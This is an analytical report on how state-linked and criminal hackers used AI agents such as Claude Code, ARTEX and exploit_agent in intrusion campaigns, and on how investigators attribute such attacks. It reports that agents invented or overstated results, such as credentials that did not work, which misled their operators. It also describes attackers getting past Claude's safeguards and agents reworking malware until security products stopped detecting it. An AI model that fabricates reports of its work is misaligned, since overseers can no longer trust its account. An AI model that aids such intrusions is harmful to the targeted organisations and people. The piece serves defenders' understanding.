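Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic did nothing for defenders, but everyone outside those agreements still has to rely on the company's word. The use of common tools doesn't fully explain why Anthropic withheld the indicators from the public either, because the attackers ran dedicated servers whose addresses it could presumably have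 listed.

The report was no more forthcoming about China. As The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, pointed out, it did not disclose how Anthropic had noticed the attack or identified the hackers. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the grounds:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
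- Its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

He said there was more he could not reveal. The overlap with earlier groups may be the strongest of these grounds, but Anthropic has not said which groups or servers it means. Many governments would be interested in technology companies and foreign agencies. Office hours are easy to fake, and they would fit a private contractor as well as a civil servant.

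Some critics found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude. The security researcher the Grugq asked why they would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group seeking secrecy would build its own system, and suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice them. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Claude Code worked well enough to be worth the risk. The choice also looks less strange now than it did in 2025, because Anthropic's 2026 report describes other Chinese-speaking hackers who used Claude heavily.

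Commentators also disputed how much the AI had helped. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said it did not show which tasks AI had accelerated beyond what standard tools could do, or how often people had to intervene. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asks why the models would do 90 percent of what attackers want when ordinary users get flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. Murray also doubted the models' reliability, but he thought the tasks were close enough to programming for Claude Code to do many of them.

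Laboratory results make the account more plausible than Tentler allowed. Two weeks after it detected the campaign, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose task length AISI estimated at 16 minutes. An agent of roughly that ability could do much useful work if a framework gave it small tasks and a person checked the results. It would also fail often, as Claude did in this campaign.

Murray suggested that invented results might explain why the hackers succeeded against only a few targets. They succeeded against four of thirty, or about 13 percent. This figure counts against the most dramatic readings of the report, but it can't show that AI made the group less effective, because nobody has published the success rate of a comparable human team against the same organisations.

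The critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the episode a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told US senator Chris Murphy that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta, which had released open-weight models, had its own stake in that argument.

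The Stack also noted that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, had said the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan later showed that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix in Clinton's example.

Anthropic had something to gain from the 2025 report, in which it urges security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it also admits that attackers got past Claude's safeguards and broke into important organisations before it stopped them, which would be an awkward thing for a company to invent about its own product. As with the security firms, the commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the percentage and the claims to be "first" than to doubt the campaign itself.

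### China's response and outside acceptance

A Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the case the day after publication. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) records Lin saying that he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless, said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The Star wrote in its headline that China "refuted" the claim, but Lin offered no evidence against it. He was right that the report had published no evidence for naming China.

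MITRE attributes the campaign Anthropic reported to a "likely China nexus" espionage group, which is a weaker claim than state sponsorship. Its entry cites Anthropic's report for nearly every technique it lists, so it is useful as a standard description of the attack but adds little independent evidence.

American politicians were less cautious about the sponsor. In a letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated that the group was state-sponsored, citing the company's report. But the committee's announcement of the letters, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which was more careful than many headlines. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified on 17 December, and members focused on the case during the hearing, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees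 explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

Details changed as others retold Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's article begins by saying that the hackers used Claude to *breach* at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said they *targeted* about 30. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's article for the security training organisation SANS, describes about 30 US targets, but Anthropic had called them global. These articles repeat Anthropic's report with new errors, so they do not independently confirm it.

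### GTG-20006 and the cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report makes a stronger case against a Russian group, GTG-20006. The company says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz", and Anthropic judged the operator's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage.

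The group mainly targeted the Ukrainian government and armed forces, along with drone manufacturers and their suppliers. It also targeted European government bodies and people connected with US foreign policy. The group used Claude at every stage, from researching targets and preparing phishing messages to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

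Anthropic reports concrete results as well as targets:

- The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.
- It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system.
- It broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels, and used that access to go after individual guests.
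- It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

The headline figure of more than 20 targeted organisations is harder to interpret because it combines organisations that appeared in the group's plans, those it probed and those it attacked. It is also a loose minimum. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, which would exceed 20 even without the targets in other countries. Otto wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which readers could take to mean that the group got into all of them.

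The Russian operators seem to have kept closer control of Claude than GTG-1002 did. Anthropic puts the case in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision, even when Claude ran commands inside a victim's network. Some routine jobs ran without human involvement, such as renewing stolen access and collecting files from victims' cloud storage. Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions in the report.

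A second espionage case shows why the evidence sometimes supports no stronger label than "state-linked". GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group stole student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency in South-East Asia. Thirteen of its agents collected public material, including US military documents, on a schedule.

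Anthropic says this collection matched the priorities of state intelligence, but does not identify an agency that directed or paid the group. It also says the operators aimed all their hands-on intrusions at victims inside China, which is hard to explain as foreign espionage alone. The operators might have been contractors, or students building a portfolio to sell or to show an employer.

None of the cyber operations in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so the laboratory records set by Mythos Preview don't reflect what their tools could do. The report can't show how common such operations are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases. It also covers influence campaigns, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens after an operation goes live.

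### Agents that invent results

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have obtained, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Klein said that after the agents listed a target's systems, they could not start testing them until a person had reviewed the list. Some of the approvals that make the campaign look closely supervised may therefore have been quality control. A group might require a person's approval because it wants to control a politically risky operation or because it can't trust the agent, and the account records may look the same in either case.

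By 2026 several groups had automated part of the checking of their agents' findings. GTG-10007 told its agents to supply evidence for the flaws they reported, and tested attack code on its own copies of the products. A criminal group retested whether its agents' findings gave working access before accepting them, and the French-speaking activist used agents to vet findings from different AI models. These checks don't make the results certain. Anthropic describes GTG-10007's findings from one month as more than a dozen "possible" zero-days (flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about), though it says the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

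Results invented by an agent can also mislead the AI company's investigators. An account may contain a report in which the agent describes breaking into a network and stealing valuable files. If the agent made up the credentials, an investigator could mistake a failed attack for a successful one. The raw output of each command is better evidence than the agent's summary, and confirmation from the victim is better still. Anthropic says it "validated" the handful of successful intrusions in 2025, but does not explain how in its report.

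Mistakes can also reveal that an attacker used AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity reported that a group it calls UTA0388, believed to be linked to China, was using language models. Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. It was highly confident in the overall judgement but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove it.

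### ChatGPT, Gemini and how much each company discloses

Public accounts of state-linked hackers' use of ChatGPT and Gemini have mostly described smaller roles for AI. OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report said that attackers had used its models for tasks such as building basic prototypes of the software that controls infected machines. OpenAI judged this work consistent with malware of low to moderate maturity. In such cases, attackers use the model as a programming aid, and OpenAI may not see whether anyone deployed the code.

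Google's analysts reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mainly for research, translation and help with code. The analysts found productivity gains but no new kinds of attack. Google has since described much more autonomous systems. Unlike Anthropic, Google has a security business that investigates victims' networks, so it can in principle compare what a hacker asked Gemini to do with what the hacker then did.

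The companies differ considerably in how much they let outsiders check:

| Report | Detail that outsiders can use | What depends on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Google on Gemini, January 2025 | Types of task, by country | Most of what individual users did |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Behaviour matched to MITRE's catalogue of methods | Who the users were, and what they did with the code |
| Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Stages of the attack and general types of tool | The victims, the link to China and the AI's share of the work |
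| Anthropic on GTG-20006, September 2026 | Named malware, a section of indicators and a related Microsoft report | Most of the victims, and what Claude did |

Volexity's report on UTA0388 included both methods and indicators, as is normal for a security firm, so other defenders could look for the attackers. But Volexity had to infer the use of AI from the results. Anthropic had seen the use of AI directly in 2025, but its report didn't give other defenders enough information to look for the attackers.

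GTG-20006 is the best supported of the AI companies' cases because another company had seen part of the same operation. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described, under the name CaptiveCrunch, the method the group used to reach hotel guests. This makes it much less likely that Anthropic mistook a plan or an agent's fabricated output for a real attack, at least for that part of the campaign. Anthropic's account records are still the only direct evidence of Claude's contribution.

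## What investigators found in victims' networks and on attackers' servers

Forensic investigators can often establish what an AI company can't: whether attackers really got into a network, and what they did there. Security firms and national response teams have three main sources of evidence:

- Logs on the victim's machines record sign-ins, commands and copied files. They can prove an intrusion, but they rarely show whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent chose each command.
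- Malware samples let investigators see what the attackers' software does. Firms can share samples and repeat each other's analysis.
- Attackers' own servers hold their tools, target lists and stolen files. An agent framework also saves its plans and results as text, so a server that its owner leaves open to the internet may contain a transcript of the operation.

Investigators who have the agent's transcript can read the attackers' goal, the failed attempts and the operator's corrections. Otherwise, they have to guess the goal from the commands. But the agent wrote much of the transcript and may have invented some of its successes, so investigators still need the victim's logs to confirm that an attack worked.

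Three of the best-documented cases of autumn 2026 (Vapor Panda, the South Korean bank thefts and Google's "exploit_agent") became public in detail because the attackers left a server exposed. A disciplined intelligence service would make that mistake less often, so these cases probably overrepresent careless operators.

### LAMEHUG, an early case

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. LAMEHUG got its commands by sending written requests to a language model over the internet, whereas most malware carries its commands with it. LAMEHUG ran the commands to gather information about the machine and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

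Google calls the LAMEHUG malware PROMPTSTEAL and counted it among the first malware families it had seen using a language model while running, a technique it described as "still nascent". LAMEHUG wasn't an agent in the sense used here, because its developers had written its requests to the model in advance and it didn't use one result to decide on the next step. Nobody approved the individual commands, so the attack had no human in the loop, even though the model had very little to decide.

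The evidence of AI use was unusually easy to check because the malware contained the attackers' requests to the model, which any firm with a sample could read.

### The Vapor Panda campaign

CrowdStrike had tracked Vapor Panda since 2021, mostly in attacks on governments, think tanks, and energy and mining companies, and had never seen it use AI-driven tools. On 17 October 2026, the firm began to see attacks coming from a single ARTEX control server. Over the next 11 days, these attacks reached organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 October, while the campaign was still running.

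According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely intrusion at a third, and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. In one batch of work, the group targeted 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors. It also targeted the presidency and several ministries at once in a European country that CrowdStrike did not name. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German summary, notes that Germany, Austria and Switzerland do not appear in CrowdStrike's report.

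The number of victims depends heavily on the definition. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives a much higher figure than the nine organisations in most of the coverage:

| Number of organisations | What CrowdStrike counted |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | Targets |
| About 140 | Confirmed compromises, plus cases where the evidence gave moderate confidence of one |
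| 9 | Confirmed activity after entry, including the installation of a backdoor |
| At least 12 others | Password attempts and searches for credentials |

The figure of 140 comes from CrowdStrike's statement to Kapko that about 70 percent of the targets fell into one of the two groups in that row. Kapko doesn't give the number in each group, and the headline reports all 140 targets as compromised. The success rate is about 4.5 percent if only the nine count, and about 70 percent if every moderate-confidence case is real. If all nine and half of the other 131 were real, the total would be about 75.

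The figures of nine and 140 can both be right, because an intruder can get into a network, leave a way back in and do nothing more for weeks. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that gaining such footholds across 200 targets costs the attackers very little. A group that wants access for later use might well have many more footholds than active intrusions.

Kapko's article does not describe the evidence for the moderate-confidence cases, which would be weaker if they rested mainly on the agents' own reports of success. CrowdStrike published within about two days of the end of the 11-day period, when many victims would barely have started investigating. Both of CrowdStrike's counts could still change a lot, as CERT Polska's account of the energy attack did.

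### What the operator did, and what the agents did

In the transcripts, CrowdStrike found messages labelled "human instruction", written in Chinese and timestamped in China Standard Time. In these messages the operator told the agents, for example, to write particular tools or obtain administrators' passwords. The agents tried several routes at once and switched when one failed.

The Vapor Panda transcripts are better evidence about autonomy than Anthropic had for its figure of 80 to 90 percent, because an investigator could count the human instructions in each intrusion and see what the agents did between them. Neither Kapko nor The Hacker News gives such a count, so the most precise description is CrowdStrike's phrase "multiple simultaneous engagements directed by a human operator".

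The operator contributed few things, but some of them were important. The old keys that the operator gave one agent came from a file exported in 2022 from the mail system of a Greek government body. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes, but it depended on somebody having already obtained and kept them. States that have been stealing data for years have large stores of such material, and agents may make it practical to search those stores for anything that still works.

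Meyers said that human intruders typically entered up to 40 commands an hour over the 15 years CrowdStrike has tracked them, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Kapko also reports requests as often as every 10 seconds, or only 360 an hour, so the higher figure presumably combines several agents working in parallel. An agent that tries many routes also issues many commands that achieve nothing, so a better measure of what AI added would be the number of organisations Vapor Panda broke into each month before and after it adopted ARTEX. CrowdStrike might have followed the group for long enough to estimate this.

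The planning agents in one intrusion used 1.4 billion input tokens, but much of that total was probably the same text counted repeatedly. Each time an agent calls a model, it usually resends its notes and recent results, and the service counts them again. An agent that sent 100,000 tokens of notes with each call would reach 1.4 billion after 14,000 calls, although it might have gathered only a modest amount of new information. The total is more useful for estimating cost. At a price of $1 per million input tokens, the input for that intrusion would cost $1,400, and even at the prices of expensive models the bill would be small for a government.

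### Has anyone confirmed it?

No government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's account in the coverage up to 3 November. Some later reports support it indirectly. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 29 November 2026) describes a US government warning about ARTEX, but the warning doesn't confirm the Vapor Panda campaign.

Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft named several more state-sponsored groups that use ARTEX, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon. The Hacker News notes that Vapor Panda overlaps with a group that the security firm Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, and some researchers treat Earth Estries as the same group as Salt Typhoon, or as overlapping with it. Microsoft may therefore have seen some of the hackers in Vapor Panda. But each company defines groups from its own data,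 so these overlaps don't establish that Vapor Panda and Salt Typhoon are the same group.

Microsoft's statement lends credibility to CrowdStrike's general claim that Chinese state hackers use ARTEX. It can't confirm that Vapor Panda entered a particular ministry. The ministries could confirm a breach, but a foreign ministry has little reason to disclose one.

### ARTEX in other hands

An account named Autumn-27 released ARTEX as open-source software on GitHub earlier in 2026. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that its developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and withdrew the public version on 8 October. According to YAC News, the FBI found that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use at the end of November.

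One copy also contained a backdoor. Whoever planted it may be able to get into the servers of hackers who run that copy. This is a problem for investigators, who normally assume the files on an attacker's server belong to the attacker.

Microsoft attributes one set of ARTEX attacks to a Chinese group it calls Storm-0940. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group exploited a breach at ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attackers stole credentials from a ConnectWise backup service and used them to try to reach its customers. Bureau of AI reports attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer environments.

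Microsoft acknowledged that most of the group's targeting failed, although the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. Microsoft also reported up to 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute and more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October. These numbers are weak evidence of AI use, because an ordinary password-guessing script can work just as fast. In nearly 98 percent of the recorded activity, the system replied that the account was locked, so the attackers were mostly trying accounts that an automatic defence had already locked.

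This case has stronger independent support than the Vapor Panda case. ConnectWise, one of the victims, published internet addresses that the attackers had used, and Microsoft found the same addresses in its own investigation. The match supports the link between the ConnectWise breach and the wider campaign, but it doesn't show who employs the group. Microsoft gives "Storm" names to groups it is still working to identify, which doesn't quite fit with the words "nation-state" in the title of its report.

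A series of thefts from South Korean financial companies came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that breaches at seven or more institutions exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The authorities had found 33 internet addresses used in the attacks. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

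*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. These add up to about 25,200, so most of the 68,000 must have been customers of other institutions, unless the banks later revised their counts.

Investigators found traces of ARTEX in the victims' networks. On the attacker's servers, CrowdStrike found open directories that contained ARTEX configuration files, records of Claude Code sessions, and notes the agent had saved. The targets in these files overlapped with the victims of breaches already in the news, which allowed the files to be linked to those breaches with high confidence. A forger could have copied the banks' names from the news, so the best test would be to compare the times in the session records with the banks' own logs, which the Korean authorities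 are in a position to do.

Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model. Users can connect Claude Code to models other than Claude, and the attacker used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for some of the Claude Code sessions. The source does not identify the model behind the other sessions. Anthropic may have had no record of much of this activity, even though headlines named its product. In September, Google had noticed a China-linked espionage group switching between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex while building an automated attack system, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so no single AI company would have seen all the requests.

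Nobody has publicly tied the bank thefts to a state. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, describes the attacker only as Chinese-speaking, and CrowdStrike found no specific plan to make money. The lack of a profit plan might suggest a government, but the attacker could also have been showing off or trying out a new tool. The victims have confirmed their losses, so in that respect the case is much better documented than Vapor Panda, but it is much weaker on attribution because no investigator has named a sponsor.

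One ARTEX victim, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), has described an attack in detail. DIVD, which finds and reports security flaws, said that attackers broke into its network in September 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the attackers went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes, used two zero-days, and generated more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts.

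DIVD attributed the attack to an AI agent acting autonomously. As the victim, it can know how fast the attack moved and what happened on its machines, but a victim can't normally see whether an operator was instructing the agent remotely. The Vapor Panda intrusions might have looked just as autonomous from inside a ministry's network. CrowdStrike knew about the human instructions because it had the transcripts.

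Greig also reports ARTEX attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and says the security firm Zscaler found that ARTEX-assisted attacks had reached dozens of industries in several countries.

### exploit_agent and the other frameworks Google found

Besides ARTEX, Google's investigators saw two other open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, according to Otto. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, gives advice on defending against the whole class of tools. The investigators have several sources of information on such attacks. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, as well as on records from Gemini and the investigators' own research.

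Google's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), contains the case that drew the most attention. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that investigators found a system called exploit_agent running on an exposed server that attackers used to prepare their operations. The system monitored popular web software for security fixes, worked out what each fix had repaired, wrote an attack on machines without the fix and launched it. It combined leading commercial models with models that ran on the attackers' own machines, where no AI company could observe them.

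Data on the server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and keeping access, including one that deleted rival hackers' access tools. The Russian-language comments in the code do not show who the attackers worked for, and the choice of French targets is not obvious evidence of an intelligence service.

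Accounts differ on how much of the attack Google believes ran without a human. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google refers to "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Otto's opening paragraph extends this to every stage of the intrusion. Riley's (2026) headline, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, keeps to the narrower claim about finding a weakness and getting in. That claim would still be true if a person then ran the scripts for exploring the network and decided what to steal.

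The term "discovery" also needs qualifying. The system rediscovered the flaws from vendors' fixes, which is much easier than finding a zero-day.

Google's evidence for automation is nonetheless very good, because the investigators had the software itself and didn't need to infer what it could do from the speed of an attack. They have published less about what it achieved. Otto doesn't say how many websites exploit_agent entered, and he notes that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, which would be a serious drawback for a spy.

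A criminal case from Google's September report was similarly automated. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes how an attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The attacker set the goal and supplied the instructions, and the agents did most of the remaining work.

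### How autonomous were the agents?

The most autonomous cases are not the ones with the best evidence of state sponsorship:

| Case | Degree of autonomy | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Ran unattended, but with fixed requests and no choice of next step | APT28, moderate confidence |
| Vapor Panda | Many agents at once, with an operator who steered them | China-based group; CrowdStrike's attribution |
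| Storm-0940 | Agents did much of the work; the operators' share is unclear | Chinese group; Microsoft's attribution |
| South Korean banks | ARTEX and coding agents; the attacker's share is unclear | None shown |
| DIVD | Unattended, in the victim's judgement | None shown |
| Credential theft in under six hours | Largely unattended after a person set the goal | None; the motive was money |
| exploit_agent | Unattended from the published fix to the attack | None shown |

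Two rows are unclear partly because reports often describe what a framework can do instead of what its user did with it. Microsoft, for example, said that ARTEX can run a whole penetration test with little human interaction. Vapor Panda's copy can too, but its operator still intervened repeatedly.

With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense. An intelligence officer who wants to keep access to a foreign ministry and avoid a diplomatic row has more reason to supervise an agent than a criminal or hobbyist, who loses little if it makes a noisy mistake on somebody's website. States may also run quieter unattended operations that nobody has caught.

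### What vendors gain, and what a rival could check

Some of these findings appeared next to advertising for the publisher's own products. Google released its November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a page promoting a product in which Gemini defends against autonomous attacks. Google's October advice on ARTEX is on a page with a button for hiring Mandiant. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda's operators had their agents check which machines ran CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor. The finding is legitimate, but it also flatters CrowdStrike, which sells the sensor.

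A claim to be first is especially valuable to a publisher, and it usually comes with a qualification. Anthropic's was the first *reported* AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Meyers called Vapor Panda the first state actor CrowdStrike had seen using agents *at this scale*. Google's was the first system to automate *discovery and exploitation*. All three can be true, but they seem to compete if the qualifications are dropped.

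Google's language also became more dramatic over the autumn. In September it wrote that the most advanced attackers were *beginning* to move from simple prompts to agents. By 16 November, according to Faisal, it said in a summary that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Some of the change reflects real events, since the ARTEX attacks on South Korea, ConnectWise and the foreign ministries all came to light in between. Meyers was more restrained about the techniques, telling Kapko that only the attacks' speed and scale were new. His remark is easier to believe because it does little to sell a new product.

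Competition gives other firms a reason to look for mistakes, and several of these cases include details they could check. Any firm whose customers were among Vapor Panda's 200 targets could search those customers' logs from 17 October onwards and look for BLOODALCHEMY, the backdoor CrowdStrike found at the nine organisations. Owners of the French websites could check whether attacks followed soon after software fixes, as Google's description of exploit_agent implies. Any traces a rival found would be evidence of the intrusions that did not depend on the original firm's word.

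Checking the AI's role is harder, because it depends largely on files that perhaps only the discovering firm has copied. Publishing the transcripts in full would help other attackers and could expose the victims' passwords. CrowdStrike could still let a national agency or a competitor read them in confidence, and publish the number of human instructions in each intrusion without revealing how the attacks worked.

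## Tracing an intrusion run by agents to a state

The Vapor Panda transcripts show what the operator told the agents to do, but not who employed the operator. Investigators usually trace an attack from a machine to the person using it, then to an organisation, and finally to a government. Evidence that settles one step may be of little use for the next.

| Step | Typical evidence | Common problem |
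|---|---|---|
| Machine | Server addresses, domain names, sign-in records | Attackers rent servers, share them and take over other people's |
| Operator | Language, working hours, reused account names | Millions of people share a language and a time zone |
| Organisation | Code, habitual methods, choice of targets, servers from earlier operations | Groups share tools, and several may want the same target |
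| Government | Payments, personnel records, intercepted orders, informants | Most of this is secret, so outsiders can't check it |

Several clues may support the same step in an attribution without supporting the next. The Chinese text and China Standard Time stamps in the Vapor Panda transcripts both suggest where the operator was, but they are weak evidence of who employed the operator. A break in activity over a Chinese holiday would make the location more certain without helping to identify the employer.

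Secret intelligence, such as an informant's report or an intercepted order, may identify the responsible government before anyone has finished examining the malware. To protect that source, the accusing government may then publish only the weaker forensic traces, so its case can look weaker than it is. A case can also look weak because the government has no better evidence, and a reader can't easily tell the difference.

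The standard academic account is *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by the political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan. They reject the idea that attribution is a technical problem which forensic evidence either solves or doesn't. In their account, investigators reduce uncertainty at three levels:

- At the tactical level, they ask how the intrusion worked.
- At the operational level, they ask what the attackers were doing and what sort of organisation could have done it.
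- At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

Findings at one level can correct those at another. An odd detail in the code may undermine a theory about motive, and knowledge of a diplomatic quarrel may help the forensic team decide where to look.

Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it". They mean that the result depends on how much skill, time and political effort a government puts in, not that a state may blame whomever it likes. How much it puts in depends on what is at stake, so a government will probably look harder for whoever attacked a power station than for whoever scanned a university.

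Technical agencies often leave it to ministers to formally blame a state. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident response team, describes Turla as an "intrusion set", meaning a collection of tools, servers and methods that repeatedly appear together, and traces it back to at least 2004. Separately from CERT-FR, the French foreign minister and the EU's foreign policy chief formally blamed the FSB.

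Before naming anyone, investigators also have to decide which incidents belong together. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* concludes from technical analysis that a single actor carried out all the attacks of 29 December 2025. The actor's identity was less certain. Vicens (2026) reports in *Polish officials blame Russian domestic spy agency for Dec 29 cyberattacks* that officials considered the FSB "likely" responsible. Grouping incidents lets investigators use evidence from one to attribute all of them, but if the grouping is wrong, they apply that evidence to attacks by someone else.

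### WhisperGate: how the suspects changed

WhisperGate was malware that destroyed data on Ukrainian government computers in January 2022, about six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. It displayed a ransom note, but paying would not have restored the data. Around the same time, someone defaced about 70 Ukrainian government websites.

Microsoft reported on 15 January that it had found no notable link to any known group, and gave the attackers a temporary label. That weekend a senior Ukrainian security official, Serhiy Demedyuk, told Reuters that Ukraine's preliminary suspect for the defacements was UNC1151, a group with ties to Belarusian intelligence. He said the destructive malware resembled tools used by APT29, a group of hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Ukraine's digital ministry said the evidence pointed to Russia.

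In May 2022 Britain said that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was almost certainly involved in both the defacements and WhisperGate. A year later Microsoft gave the attackers a permanent name, Cadet Blizzard, and said they were a GRU group separate from the two better-known ones. In September 2024 the United States and its allies named the GRU's Unit 29155, which was already known for sabotage and attempted assassinations in Europe. American prosecutors charged five of its officers, along with a Russian civilian whom they had first charged in June.

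It took 32 months to trace the malware to named officers. Suspicion of Russia came within days and held up, but the suspected organisation changed from a Belarusian-linked group and possibly the SVR to the GRU, and then to a unit that few people associated with hacking. This one case doesn't show that countries are generally easier to identify than agencies, but it is a good reason to treat the name of a specific unit in a first-week report as provisional, especially when it relies on resemblance to older malware.

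### Olympic Destroyer: evidence planted for analysts

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware soon known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' wifi, website and ticketing. Security firms compared its code with older samples, and within weeks various analysts had pointed out similarities to North Korean, Chinese and Russian tools.

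The best match for Olympic Destroyer was with North Korea, but somebody must have copied the matching evidence from North Korean malware. Programs often contain a small record of the tools that built them, and the Russian security firm Kaspersky found that the record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky's researchers then compared the record with the rest of the program and found that it listed older build tools than the ones that had produced the code.

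Olympic Destroyer used a false flag, evidence planted to make an operation look like someone else's work. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included it. Russia also had a plausible motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred it from competing under its own flag over doping.

The forgers failed because they changed one piece of evidence and left others that contradicted it. Analysts who relied only on the match with Lazarus would have blamed the wrong country, and the match was so exact that it might have seemed conclusive. It is hard to know how often false flags succeed, because one that was never detected would be recorded as a correct attribution.

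A false flag can be useful even if it doesn't convince everyone. After the Olympic Destroyer malware attack, analysts disagreed about which of three countries was responsible, and more than two and a half years passed before charges were filed.

### Can an agent imitate a particular group?

If an AI agent chooses the commands, an attacker's habits may reflect the agent more than the people who run it. An operator could also tell the agent to imitate another country's hackers. In June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Synthetic APTs*. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled group that pursues its targets for a long time, usually on behalf of a state.

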